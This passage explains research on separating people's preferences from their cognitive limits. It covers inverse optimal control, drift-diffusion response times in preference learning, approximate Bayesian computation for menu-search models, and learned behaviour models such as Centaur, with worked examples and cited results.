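Inverse optimal control infers the costs behind a continuous movement, much as IRL infers the rewards behind a sequence of separate actions. A cost is a negative reward. In Schultheis and colleagues' model of reaching, the person wants to move their hand to a target, and three unknown numbers describe how much they mind effort during the movement, and speed and acceleration at the end. The person can't sense their own position perfectly, so they act on a belief about it. Because the observer can't see this belief, the observer keeps a probability distribution over what it might be, as in the experiments on forgetting.

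The researchers tested the method on simulated reaches. When the observer knew how noise grows with force, the error in the inferred costs was 0.027 on a logarithmic scale. When the observer left this kind of noise out, the error was 1.766, about 65 times as large. Giving the observer a constant noise level equal to the true average reduced the error only to 0.702. The observer therefore has to know what the noise depends on as well as how large it is.

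These tests recovered preferences when the noise was known. Schultheis and colleagues also fitted the model to the reaches of a rhesus monkey, and simulations with the inferred preferences looked much like the real movements. But nobody knows how much the monkey minded effort, so the match doesn't establish that the inferred preferences were right.

A later method from *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty* (2023) infers costs and noise together. One of its tests uses a simulated person who crosses a dark room to reach a target. The person's sense of their own position has an error of 0.2 times their distance from a light, so they are off by about 1 unit when they are 5 units away, and by only 0.2 when they are 1 unit away. Their total cost is

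(final distance from target)² + Σ [½ (effort)² + c (horizontal distance from light)²]

The parameter c is how much the person likes light. Its true value was zero, but the person still went towards the light first, away from the target, to find out where they were. The method inferred a value of c close to zero and roughly the right amount of perceptual noise. A comparison method with no model of perceptual noise correctly inferred the target but concluded that the person liked being near the light, just as a method with no model of forgetting could conclude that a forgetful person likes the room they keep going back to.

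In simulated reaching, the method estimated two costs and two kinds of noise with a typical error of 11%, while the comparison method's was 93%. The method succeeded at inferring preferences and limits together, but it was given the form of the cost function and how the simulated people moved and perceived, so it had to estimate only four numbers.

### Three people following a blob

Straub and Rothkopf (2022), in *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics*, applied this approach to real people. Three participants used a mouse to follow a blurry blob that moved at random across a screen, at six levels of contrast. A participant's cursor may lag because they can't see the blob clearly, have an unsteady hand, find it tiring to keep moving the mouse, or have the wrong idea of how the blob moves.

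The researchers compared a model of perception alone with one that included all of these factors. They checked both models against separate measurements of how well each person could see the blob, taken from a task with simple two-way choices. At the five higher levels of contrast, the perception-only model estimated perceptual uncertainty at 3.46 times the separately measured value, and the full model at 2.39 times. The full model also reproduced the timing of people's movements better, with a correlation of 0.86 instead of 0.61. According to the full model, two of the three participants expected the blob to keep drifting in the same direction, although it did not.

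The remaining gap is much larger than it first appeared. The original article gave the two ratios as 1.73 and 1.20, but Straub and Rothkopf explain in *Correction* (2024) that their code had multiplied by √2 instead of dividing. The mistake made the full model seem to agree almost perfectly with the separate test. With the corrected figures, the full model still agrees better than the perception-only model does, but it seems to be missing something. At the lowest contrast, where the full model's estimate was 4.40 times the measured value, Straub and Rothkopf suggest that people may have given up following a blob they could still see.

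The study also had no independent measure of how much the participants minded effort, which matters if a clinician wants to use such estimates. *Study protocol TransTAM*, a plan for research on emotional disorders, cites evidence that physical effort feels more burdensome to people with major depression and that anxious people move less variably. Slow movement could therefore come from low motivation or from a problem with movement itself. *Using Optimal Control to Disambiguate the Effect of Depression* uses two joystick tasks to address this ambiguity. In the first, people push the stick as fast as they can when a car moves. In the second, they drive a car quickly to a stop line without crossing it. Only the second task requires them to balance speed against the risk of overshooting.

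### When people misunderstand the controls

People can be wrong about what their own actions do, just as the participants who expected the blob to drift were wrong about how the world moves. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) models a person who acts sensibly according to an incorrect internal model of the controls. It calculates the value of an action much as in any MDP, but replaces the true probability of reaching state s′ with T(s′ | s, a), the probability the person assigns to it. The observer first watches the person do tasks with known goals and looks for the T that makes the person's actions most probable. The observer then keeps this T fixed and uses it to infer what the person wants in a new task.

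The first stage needs several goals. If the observer sees only one, they can explain any action by supposing the person thinks every button leads straight to the goal. That explanation fails with several goals, because the same button can't lead straight to all of them.

Reddy and colleagues tested both stages on a simulated person in a 7-by-7 grid who had mixed up the four direction buttons. Standard IRL, which assumed that the person understood the buttons, failed to learn the person's rewards. After the first stage had recovered the mix-up, the same IRL method learned the rewards accurately. Another method, for learning the rewards and the mix-up together, did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method. The researchers note that their method could in principle work without known goals, but that the person's beliefs are then usually too hard to learn.

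They then had 12 people play Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game that Hong and colleagues also used. The players often crashed, and the method inferred that they were playing as if the game ran more slowly than it did. To help them, a program estimated where a player expected each button press to take the craft, and chose the action that would actually take it there. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. When asked whether the craft did what they intended, they gave an average agreement rating of 5.25 out of 7 with the help and 2.75 without it.

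Everyone in the human experiment was trying to land between two flags, so the method inferred their beliefs with the goal already known. The experiment didn't test whether the method could learn what a real person wants. The improvement is also only indirect evidence that the inferred beliefs were right. The craft moved 30% more slowly with assistance, which might have made landing easier regardless of what the player believed.

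In *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020) infer the reward function and the internal model together. Their task comes from neuroscience experiments in which an animal moves through a virtual landscape to find a firefly. The firefly blinks briefly and disappears, and the animal earns a reward for stopping close enough to where the firefly was. There are no landmarks, so the animal has to use the way the ground seems to flow past to judge how far it has gone.

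Suppose the animal keeps stopping short of the fireflies. It may think it moves faster than it does, or it may dislike effort and stop at the near edge of the rewarded area. Testing it with fireflies at different distances would help an observer tell which. An animal that overestimates its speed by 25% covers only 80% of any distance, so it falls further short of distant fireflies. An animal that is saving effort should fall short by roughly the same amount each time, and may ignore fireflies that are too far away.

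Each combination of rewards and beliefs would normally need its own policy, which was also an obstacle to inferring goals and forgetting together. Kwon and colleagues instead trained one neural network to act well for any combination they gave it, then searched for the combination that best explained the observed movements. With 500 fireflies, the estimates closely matched the true values. All of this was in simulation, with an agent from the family of models that the observer considered. In an earlier version of the work, also called *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019) warn that inferring both rewards and beliefs is in general an ill-posed problem, solvable only if the model is constrained enough.

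### What the time taken adds to a choice

A choice takes time as well as movement, and people tend to decide faster when they have a stronger preference. Psychologists usually describe this with the drift-diffusion model. In this model, a person choosing between tea and coffee gathers noisy evidence about which they would like more. The running total starts at zero and changes by v per second on average, with random noise of variance 1 per second. The person chooses tea when the total reaches a and coffee when it reaches −a. The drift v represents the strength of their preference, and the boundary a represents their caution, since a distant boundary means they wait for more evidence. The model implies that

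P(tea) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

mean decision time = (a / v) tanh(av)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as av increases. The first formula is the Boltzmann rule for two options, with β equal to 2a if v is the difference in value. Preference-learning researchers call this rule the Bradley–Terry model, and *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) points out that the model described here is consistent with it. Choice probabilities depend only on the product av, so we can't tell a strong preference from a cautious decision from choices alone.

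| Drift v | Boundary a | Chooses tea | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 3.05 s |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 s |
| 3 | 1 | 99.8% | 0.33 s |
| 6 | 1 | Over 99.99% | 0.17 s |

The people in the first two rows make the same choices, but the one with the weaker preference takes four times as long. If p is the share of choices for tea and T is the mean decision time, an observer can calculate the drift directly:

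v = √[(2p − 1) ln(p / (1 − p)) / 2T]

This resolves the earlier problem of whether the person who takes a biscuit 88% of the time likes it a lot and is careless, or likes it less and is careful. Response times also help in the last two rows, where both people choose tea almost every time. We can learn very little from their choices about how much they prefer it, but one decides twice as fast as the other.

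The gain in information can be large. Suppose the observer already knows that a is 1 and wants to estimate v. When v is 1, one decision time provides about 80% as much Fisher information, a standard statistical measure, as one choice. When v is 3, it provides about 33 times as much, because the choices are nearly always the same.

### Time spent on other things

A response time includes the time a person takes to see the options and move a finger to a button, as well as the time they take to decide. Suppose two people are equally cautious (a = 1). The first strongly prefers tea (v = 3) and decides in 0.33 seconds, but has stiff hands and needs another 0.9 seconds to see the options and press the button. The second has a milder preference (v = 1) and decides in 0.76 seconds, but needs only 0.3 seconds for the rest. Their total times are 1.23 and 1.06 seconds, so an observer who compares the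 totals will think the second person has the stronger preference.

The observer has to subtract this extra time, which psychologists call non-decision time, and can estimate it from the same responses. A constant delay raises the average response time but doesn't change how much the times vary. When v and a are both 1, for example, response times have a standard deviation of 0.58 seconds with or without a delay. The observer can therefore work out v and a from the choices and the spread of the times, then use the average to find the delay. This fails if the delay varies, for example because some buttons are smaller or further away and take longer to reach.

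### Where the person looks

The basic model assumes that people weigh both options equally throughout. Krajbich, Armel and Rangel proposed in 2010 that people partly discount whichever option they aren't looking at. While someone looks at the tea, the drift towards tea is proportional to

V(tea) − θ V(coffee)

and while they look at the coffee, it is proportional to

θ V(tea) − V(coffee)

The cognitive parameter θ is 1 if gaze makes no difference and 0 if the person completely ignores the option they aren't looking at. In the snack experiment, the best estimate was about 0.3.

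Suppose someone values tea at 3 and coffee at 4, and θ is 0.3. If they look at each drink half the time, the average drift is 0.5 × 1.8 − 0.5 × 3.1 = −0.65, which favours coffee. If they look at the tea 70% of the time, perhaps because it is in a brighter box, the average drift is 0.7 × 1.8 − 0.3 × 3.1 = 0.33, which favours tea. An observer who ignores gaze would infer the wrong preference, but one who knows θ and tracks the person's eyes could correct for the extra time spent looking at the tea.

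The correction depends on why the person looked at the tea for longer. If the bright box drew their attention, the extra looking distorted the choice. But people may also look longer at something because they already like it, in which case correcting for gaze removes some of the evidence of preference. Moving the bright box from one drink to the other would help separate these two explanations.

### Learning preferences from hesitation

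Several recent methods use response times to learn from people's choices between two options. Developers often use such choices to train language models to give answers that people like. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) is an early example of using response times. According to *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025), this approach learned from substantially less data than methods that used only choices. *ResponseRank* (2025) cites other work in which response times improved predictions of choices the model had not seen.

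Response times may help most when people have different preferences. Suppose eight people in a group slightly prefer answer A (v = 0.5) and two strongly prefer answer B (v = −3), all with a = 1. The group will choose A 58% of the time on average, so an observer who treats them as one person will infer a mild preference for A. But the average drift is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 3 = −0.2, which favours B. Response times reveal the strength of the minority's preference, which the choices don't show, because the minority decides in 0.33 seconds on average while the majority takes 0.92. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* aims to estimate this average drift even when each person's identity is unknown.

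*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies a system that must adapt to a new person from a few examples of their choices. It proves that choices alone aren't always enough for this, and that adding response times solves the problem. The formulas above show why. If a tea choice counts as 1 and a coffee choice as −1, the average choice divided by the average decision time is exactly v/a, which is proportional to the strength of the preference.

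That ratio can mislead because the paper's equations place the boundaries at ½ and −½ for everyone. If one person is twice as cautious as another, they will seem to care half as much. A group average has the same weakness, because it gives more weight to people who decide quickly. Some of them may feel strongly, but others may just be hasty or find the options easier to compare. The drift also combines how much someone cares about a difference with how clearly they can see it, so an expert who spots a small error at once may have a higher drift than a beginner who would care about it more.

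*Preference Learning with Response Time* uses a method with a property called Neyman orthogonality, which means that small errors in estimating how long people take have almost no effect on the inferred rewards. This assumes the timing model is right, so it doesn't help if response times mostly reflect something other than preference, such as how much people have to read.

Response times are much harder to interpret when people compare long answers from language models, because the comparison can take minutes and most of that time is spent reading, not hesitating. A researcher could show both answers first and start the clock only when the buttons appear, but many people would have already decided by then. Comparing each person only with themselves, on answers of similar length, would remove some of the differences in caution and reading speed, but not the delays when someone stops to check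 a fact or answer the phone.

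## How can cognitive limits be measured separately from preferences?

An observer can avoid much of the ambiguity between limits and preferences by giving people a task in which their goal is already clear. Someone who has agreed to find the word "Print" in a menu and click it quickly has a known goal for the moment, so the time they take is evidence about their vision, memory and movement. The observer estimates the cognitive parameter θ in this test, then carries the estimate into a task where the goal is unknown. In the averaging formula, the test result takes the place of a general prior for θ:

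P(D | R) = Σ P(D | R, θ) × P(θ | D_test)

Here D_test is the person's behaviour in the test. Asking the diner to list the restaurants near the office was such a test. Reddy and colleagues used the same strategy when they learned how a simulated person misunderstood the controls before inferring what that person wanted. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) gives a general framework in which researchers specify some parts of a behaviour model and learn the rest. In the test they would specify the goal and learn the cognitive limit, which they would then hold fixed while learning the person's goal.

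### Does the measurement carry over?

The formula uses the same θ for the test and for the new task, which assumes that the limit doesn't change with the task, the day or the stakes. The best evidence is about changes from day to day. In Hake and colleagues' weekly quizzes, memory scores correlated at 0.70 between assessments. If such scores follow a bell curve, people who are one standard deviation more forgetful than average on one day will be, on average, 0.7 standard deviations more forgetful than average on another, and about one in six of them will be less forgetful than average. Averaging four assessments would raise the correlation to about 0.90, provided that the fluctuations are independent.

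The correlation between repeated tests can be low even if people's limits are stable from day to day. The expected correlation is the variance between people divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the measurement error. Suppose a test measures forgetting rates with a standard error of 10 percentage points. If the true rates in a group have a standard deviation of 10 points, the expected correlation is 0.5. It falls to 0.2 if the standard deviation is 5 points, even though the test is just as precise for each person.

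More testing can't correct for differences between tasks. Some experiments found that people's speed of forgetting adapts to the pattern of a task, and practice made van Opheusden's players plan further ahead. People may also notice more when more depends on it. An observer might then do better to carry over a rule, such as how much an object has to matter before the person notices it, than a number, such as the share of objects they noticed in the test. The observer would still need evidence that the rule stays the same between tasks.

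### Fitting a model that can only be run

Estimating θ from a test normally requires the likelihood, P(D | θ). For many models of cognition, the likelihood can't be written as a formula, because the model is a program that simulates glances, memories and movements, and a vast number of different sequences of these could produce the same click time. Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) uses simulations instead.

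In the ten-lunch example, suppose we know that the diner prefers A and want to infer how often they forget it, but can't calculate any probabilities directly. We assume that the forgetting rate is 20%, 50% or 80%, each equally likely. We simulate ten lunches 1,000 times at each rate and keep only the runs with exactly two visits to A, as in the real record. About 0, 59 and 301 runs remain, so the posterior probability of the 80% rate is 301/360, or 84%.

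With a longer record, hardly any simulation would match exactly, so ABC keeps those that come close enough:

P(D | θ) ≈ P(d(D, D_sim) < ε | θ)

The discrepancy d measures how far the simulated data D_sim are from the real data, and ε is the tolerance. Multiplying by the prior and rescaling gives an approximate posterior. If we also accept runs with one or three visits to A, the posterior for the 80% rate falls to 78%, because the looser tolerance lets in more runs from the wrong rates.

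### What click times revealed

Kangasrääsiö, Athukorala and colleagues (2016), in *Inferring Cognitive Models from Data using Approximate Bayesian Computation*, used this method to infer properties of people's vision and memory from the time they took to use a menu. 21 people saw a word and then looked for it in menus of eight items, about 10% of which didn't contain it. Their model simulates a user who looks at one item at a time, loses reward as time passes and gains a large reward for the right answer.

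Each candidate value needed its own simulated user, which learned to search menus by practising on 20 million of them. One run took about six hours, so the researchers couldn't test closely spaced values. They fitted a smooth curve to the discrepancies found so far and used it to choose values that looked promising or were still uncertain. A hundred runs on 40 processors took 20 hours.

They first estimated only how long the eyes rest on an item. An earlier version of the model had used 400 milliseconds, a figure from another study of a similar search task, and predicted an average search time of 1.49 seconds, about 60% longer than the real average of 0.92 seconds. ABC estimated 244 milliseconds, which gave a prediction of 0.93 seconds. A value taken from one task may therefore not transfer well even to a similar task.

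The average was accurate, but when the word was missing from the menu, the simulated user took four to six times as long as real people to give up. Kangasrääsiö and colleagues then fitted the model separately to menus with and without the word, and added three abilities or delays to it, one after another.

| Model | Seconds, word missing | Seconds, word present | Looks, word missing | Looks, word present |
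|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.50 | 0.77 | 6.0 | 3.1 |
| Adds a delay for clicking | 1.30 | 1.00 | About 6 | About 3 |
| Also adds memory of the menu | 0.57 | 0.98 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Also adds vision of neighbouring items | 0.64 | 1.00 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Real people | 0.49 | 0.97 | 1.9 | 2.2 |

Adding memory made the largest difference. People saw the same menus repeatedly, and the new parameter was the probability of recalling the whole menu at the first glance. The models were fitted only to click times, yet the last two also predicted how many items people looked at, which the experimenters had recorded with an eye tracker. This is good evidence for the inferred abilities, though the researchers had seen the eye-tracking data before deciding what to add.

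The estimated probability of recall fell from 87% to 69% when vision of neighbouring items was added to the model. Seeing several items at once is another way to finish in one or two looks, so the model could explain the same times with a lower probability of recall. The estimate of memory therefore depends on which other abilities the model includes.

### From a population to one person

One person's record is often too short to fit a model from scratch, so Kangasrääsiö and colleagues used the whole group's estimates as the starting point when fitting their model to five individuals. Their prior for a new person's recall was centred on 69%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

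Suppose the prior from a group has a mean recall probability of 70% and a standard deviation of 20 points, and a new person's clicks suggest 50% with the same standard deviation. The observer should weight the two equally and estimate about 60%. If more clicks reduce the standard deviation of the person's own estimate to 5 points, the combined estimate is about 51%. The prior prevents extreme estimates when there are few clicks, and matters less as clicks accumulate. It also pulls estimates for unusual people towards the group average, and would mislead if, say, the group were students and the new person were eighty years old.

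The five estimates of recall ranged from 54% to 76%. For most of the five people, the personal models improved at least three of the four predictions in the table. This comparison used the same records as the fit, so some of the improvement may come from fitting chance features of each record. The model also fit one person poorly, who looked at an average of 3.1 items when the word was missing but 2.7 when it was present, perhaps because they checked carefully before giving up. Changing recall or vision in the model could only partly reproduce that habit.

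### When several sets of limits fit

In *Parameter Inference for Computational Cognitive Models with Approximate Bayesian Computation*, Kangasrääsiö, Jokinen and colleagues (2019) fitted a slightly simpler version of the menu model using several methods. One method selected parameter values only by how well they matched the click times, while ABC also used prior knowledge.

| Parameter | Best match alone | ABC with prior knowledge |
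|---|---|---|
| Time spent looking at an item | 150 ms | 220 ms |
| Delay for clicking | 430 ms | 290 ms |
| Probability of recalling the menu | 22% | 58% |

A person with quick eyes, a slow click and a poor memory takes about as long as a person with slower eyes, a faster click and a better memory. The data alone slightly favoured the first description, but it puts the average look at 150 milliseconds, which is implausible because other research puts it at 225 to 400. Part of the difference may come from the computing, since neither search had fully converged after hundreds of processor-hours.

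Differences of this size can change an inferred preference. If the diner in the ten lunches remembered restaurant A on 22% of days, the record would favour "prefers A" by about 60 to 1. If they remembered it on 58% of days, the same record would slightly favour "prefers B". An observer who carried over only the best-fitting estimate would be unjustifiably confident, whereas carrying over the whole posterior would leave them unsure.

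A better test can separate the effects of recall, search and clicking delay. Nobody can recall a menu they have never seen, so using new menus would rule out recall. Highlighting the target word would also remove most of the search, leaving mainly the clicking delay. Measuring search and clicking delay in this way would make it much easier to estimate recall from familiar menus.

Other parameters are hard to estimate because they barely affect behaviour. Kangasrääsiö and colleagues also refitted an ACT-R model of people learning to solve mathematical problems. Four fitting methods roughly agreed on how active a memory must be before it can be retrieved, but their estimates of a constant added to every memory's activation ranged from 6.9 to 16.9. The model predicted the problem-solving times about equally well across much of that range. An observer should treat the constant as unknown in any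 other task where it matters.

### Doing the computation in advance

ABC must be rerun for each person. In the menu study, fitting one individual took 22 hours on 60 processors, which is too slow for an assistant that has to respond during a conversation. Newer methods do most of the computation beforehand. Researchers draw many sets of parameters from the prior, simulate a person's behaviour with each set, and train a neural network to infer the parameters from the behaviour. The trained network can then give a posterior for a new person almost immediately.

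In *Amortized Inference with User Simulations*, Moon, Oulasvirta and Lee (2023) tested this approach on typing, menu selection and pointing. In *Differentiable User Models*, Hämäläinen and colleagues (2023) trained fast substitutes for slow cognitive models. This let an assistant use such a model while someone was searching a menu, which had previously required hours of computation during the interaction.

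These networks normally have to be retrained whenever a researcher changes the model. In *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling*, Huang, Schumacher and colleagues (2026) trained a single network to fit more than 14.6 billion versions of three families of decision models, including the drift-diffusion model. Training took about a day on one graphics processor. The network's estimates were only slightly less accurate than those of networks trained for one version, and its posteriors were well calibrated, meaning that a range with 90% posterior probability contained the true value about 90% of the time.

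Faster estimation can't make up for information that the test didn't collect. When Huang and colleagues extended the method to the model of gaze and choice, neither it nor a network trained specially for that model could reliably recover how much people discount the option they aren't looking at. An observer who needs this parameter, for example to correct for a brightly lit box, needs a different test. More trials help with parameters that the test does reveal. Going from 200 to 1,000 trials reduced the average error by 31 to 40%.

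### Choosing the most informative test

A good test is likely to give different results for different values of θ. Its expected information gain is the mutual information between θ and the result, which is how much the result should reduce the observer's uncertainty about θ on average. Suppose a person's probability of forgetting a picture at each step is fixed at either 0.1 or 0.4, and the observer thinks the two rates are equally likely. The table shows the expected information gain from asking about the picture after different delays.

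| Steps before the question | Remembers if the rate is 0.1 | Remembers if the rate is 0.4 | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 60% | 0.06 nats |
| 3 | 73% | 22% | 0.14 nats |
| 20 | 12% | Almost 0% | 0.04 nats |

Asking after three steps is more than twice as informative as asking after one. The observer then uses the answer to update the probabilities and choose the next delay.

Calculating the best test each time can be slow, so Keurulainen, Westerlund and colleagues (2023), in *Amortised Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation for User Models of Pointing*, trained a program to choose the tests and estimate the parameters. They trained it on simulated people, with more reward the closer its estimates were to the true values. In a simple demonstration, locating the middle of an S-shaped curve, its mean squared error was 2.0, compared with 6.3 for a version without access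 to earlier results and 14.4 for random tests.

In the main tests, simulated people looked at a target on a screen, and the program chose the target's size and distance. After four tests, its estimates correlated closely with the true values. But one limit could make another harder to estimate. In a version where the program received only the total time and the final position, its estimates explained 80% of the variation in movement noise when the simulated people saw well, and 54% when they saw poorly.

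The last version added a key that people pressed when they thought they were looking at the target. People who want to hit the target can still differ in how much they care about speed compared with avoiding mistakes. The program therefore estimated this preference together with noise in eye movements, noise in vision and the fixed time each movement takes. All four estimates correlated well with the true values, but the estimate of the preference was the least accurate. The program also chose closer targets than before, possibly because very hard targets reveal little about how people balance speed against accuracy.

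Keurulainen and colleagues recover limits and a preference at once, but the preference is a single number and their simulated people obey the model exactly. They leave tests on real people to future work. The result still matters for test design, because an instruction to be "quick and accurate" lets each person choose how to balance speed and accuracy. An observer who assumes the wrong balance will attribute some of the person's caution to poor eyesight.

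### Checking a model of typing

*A Workflow for Building Computationally Rational Models of Human Behavior* (Chandramouli, Shi and colleagues, 2024) sets out the steps for building and checking such models, using touchscreen typing as an example. The researcher specifies the task, the person's limits and the reward, trains a simulated person to do well under those limits, fits the limits to data, and then looks for errors. Most models go through this cycle several times. The simulated typist has blurred vision away from the point of gaze, a finger that sometimes misses, and a memory of the typed text that becomes less certain with time. The reward combines speed and accuracy.

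Before fitting the model, the researchers checked whether plausible cognitive limits produced realistic typing speeds. They took ranges for the limits from earlier studies and simulated 100 typing episodes with values drawn from those ranges. The simulated speeds had a spread similar to that of real people. If every simulated typist had been far too slow, the researchers would have needed to change the ranges or the model.

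Parameter recovery is a check on the fitting method. A researcher chooses values for the cognitive limits, simulates a person with those limits and tries to infer the values from the simulated behaviour. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* notes that researchers can analyse such "fake" data much like real data. If many different values produce the same behaviour, the estimates will miss the true ones, which exposes trade-offs like the one between clicking and recall. Good recovery shows that the method would work if people behaved like the model, but not that they do. For example, a model that wrongly assumes everyone reads menus from bottom to top might still pass a recovery test perfectly.

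Real data can reveal that kind of mistake. Huang and colleagues applied their well-calibrated network to data from 72 people judging whether statements were true. The fitted drift-diffusion model tended to predict faster responses than people gave, with an average error of 110 milliseconds. Huang and colleagues point out that the decision model, not the network, may be the cause.

Researchers can also remove a feature from a model to see whether its predictions get worse, or compare rival models. Standard scores for comparing models reward a good fit and penalise extra parameters, but many of them need the likelihood, which simulation models usually lack. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing how well each model predicts data left out of the fit. Data from new conditions are the most useful for this test, because two sets of limits that fit one task equally well may predict almost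 the same behaviour in further trials of that task.

Chandramouli and colleagues compared their typist with an older model and with people typing with one finger.

| Measure | People | Older model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per minute | 27.2 | 25.2 | 28.9 |
| Backspaces per sentence | 2.6 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Errors left in the text | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Shifts of gaze | 3.9 | 4.2 | 5.5 |
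| Time spent looking at the keyboard | 70% | 87% | 71% |

The new model matched typists' behaviour more closely on speed, backspaces and time spent looking at the keyboard, while the older model was closer on errors and shifts of gaze. The better choice therefore depends on what an observer wants to infer. Someone studying how much typists care about mistakes would have reason to distrust the new model.

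The researchers then kept the fitted limits and changed the keyboard to test directly whether the limits transfer between tasks. On two commercial keyboards that the model had not seen, people typed 30.5 and 32.7 words per minute and used about two backspaces per sentence. The model predicted about 28 words per minute and nearly four backspaces per sentence on both. The speed predictions are reasonable for unfamiliar layouts, but they miss the difference between the keyboards. An observer who trusted the model would see people typing faster and correcting less than expected, and could wrongly conclude that the typists were in a hurry.

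## Can the model of cognition be learned from data instead of specified by researchers?

Researchers could see what the typing and menu models got wrong because they knew what people were trying to do. An observer who doesn't know the goal can't check a hand-written model this way. One response is to have a program learn the model from records of what people do.

The best argument for learning the model is that models specified by researchers cover few biases. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. An observer whose model allows only for impatience might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. Nobody has a complete list of such biases, but data are now plentiful. *Post-training makes large language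 models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) presents Psych-201, a collection of 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people.

The best argument for specifying the model is that a program trained on data can predict a person's choices without separating what they want from their cognitive limits. If a diner chooses restaurant B on eight days in ten, a program that has learned this frequency predicts their choices equally well whether they forget restaurant A or dislike it. A model specified by researchers also has implications for new situations. If the diner goes to B because they forget A, a reminder should send them to A, but a program trained on data without reminders has no basis for predicting this.

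### Learning how someone plans

Shah and colleagues tested the idea on simulated people crossing 14-by-14 grids, in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One simulated person planned perfectly. Two discounted hyperbolically, one naively like Alice and one with foresight like Beth. Another looked only a few steps ahead. Of the last two, one overestimated how reliably its moves would work and the other underestimated it. Each of the six also had a version with Boltzmann noise, for a total of twelve.

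The learned behaviour model is a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. Its structure imitates ten rounds of the Bellman update, but it learns the details of the update from data. To reproduce someone's behaviour, researchers can adjust either the network or the rewards while holding the other fixed.

Behaviour alone can't identify preferences, and Shah and colleagues tried two ways around this problem. In the known-rewards method, a network learns how a person plans from 7,000 grids whose rewards the observer knows, and the observer then uses the network to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. Reddy and colleagues' two-stage method for misunderstood controls works the same way. In the rational-start method, the observer knows no rewards. The network first learns to imitate simulated perfect planners, and the observer then adjusts the network and the estimated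 rewards together to fit the person's behaviour. Both methods assume that a person plans the same way on every grid.

The score is the reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards, as a share of the maximum possible. The table averages the published results over the people with and without noise.

| Method | Six people without noise | Six people with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes perfect planning | 87% | 47% |
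| Network that assumes Boltzmann rationality | 75% | 85% |
| Network with known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network with rational start | 87% | 86% |
| Exact calculation that assumes near-perfect planning | 96% | 48% |

Learning did well in both columns, while each fixed assumption did badly in one. Learning helped most with the noisy hyperbolic discounters. With known rewards, the network that learned their bias scored about 99%, and the one that assumed Boltzmann rationality scored about 76%. But for the people without noise, learning the bias was no better on average than assuming perfect planning.

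For the perfect planner, an exact calculation scored 98% and the known-rewards network 87%, so Shah and colleagues argue that the loss from using an approximate network is much larger than the gain from learning the bias. They expect observers to need a middle ground between learned and specified models for the foreseeable future. The last row of the table supports them only for people without noise. The exact calculation scored just 9% for the otherwise rational person with Boltzmann noise, although one that allowed for the noise might have done much better.

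The rational start was essential. When the program adjusted the network and the rewards together without it, the inferred rewards were worth only 3% of the maximum. Yet this version best predicted what people would do after the walls had moved. For the perfect planner, it predicted 72% of moves, compared with 64% for the version with a rational start and 26% for the exact calculation, even though the exact calculation inferred nearly perfect rewards. These figures understate how accurately the methods modelled the person, because several moves are often equally good.

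The study also had far more data than any observer of a real person could collect. Each of the 8,000 records was a complete policy, meaning the action the person would take from every square. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that real people probably have different biases in different tasks.

### A language model trained on psychology experiments

Centaur is the best-known attempt to learn a general model of human behaviour from data. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built it from Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, including the instructions, what each participant saw, which key they pressed and what happened next. The collection, Psych-101, contains 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. They then added new weights, equal to 0.15% of the model's size, and trained these to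 predict the participants' responses.

Centaur was trained on data from 90% of the participants and tested on the rest. Its average log loss was 0.44 per choice, equivalent to giving every actual choice a probability of 64%. Psychologists' specialised models scored 0.56, equivalent to 57%, and Llama without the extra training scored 0.58. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments compared.

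The comparison is somewhat unfair to the specialised models, because the test participants were new and each model had to use a single set of parameters for everyone. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out that psychologists normally fit such models to each person. An observer interested in one person's limits would do the same.

Centaur also did well when the tasks changed. It scored 0.51 against a specialised model's 0.61 (lower is better) when a game about spaceships became one about magic carpets, and 0.42 against 0.98 when a third slot machine was added to a choice between two. On logical reasoning problems, which were deliberately excluded from Psych-101, it scored 1.65 against Llama's 1.92.

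### Does Centaur use the task?

Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, argue that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in people's earlier choices, such as a tendency to repeat the last one. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this on the four tasks that Centaur predicted best. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four when they deleted the instructions or replaced them with an order to always answer J. When they deleted everything except the sequence of key-presses, it still beat them on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues, though it predicted best with the original text.

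The tests with altered instructions are weaker evidence than they look. The rest of the text still described each tree, the person's choice and the points at stake, so a careful reader could have worked out the task. A person who has often pressed other keys is also clearly not following an order to press J, and a good predictor should take that into account. The result with only key-presses is harder to dismiss.

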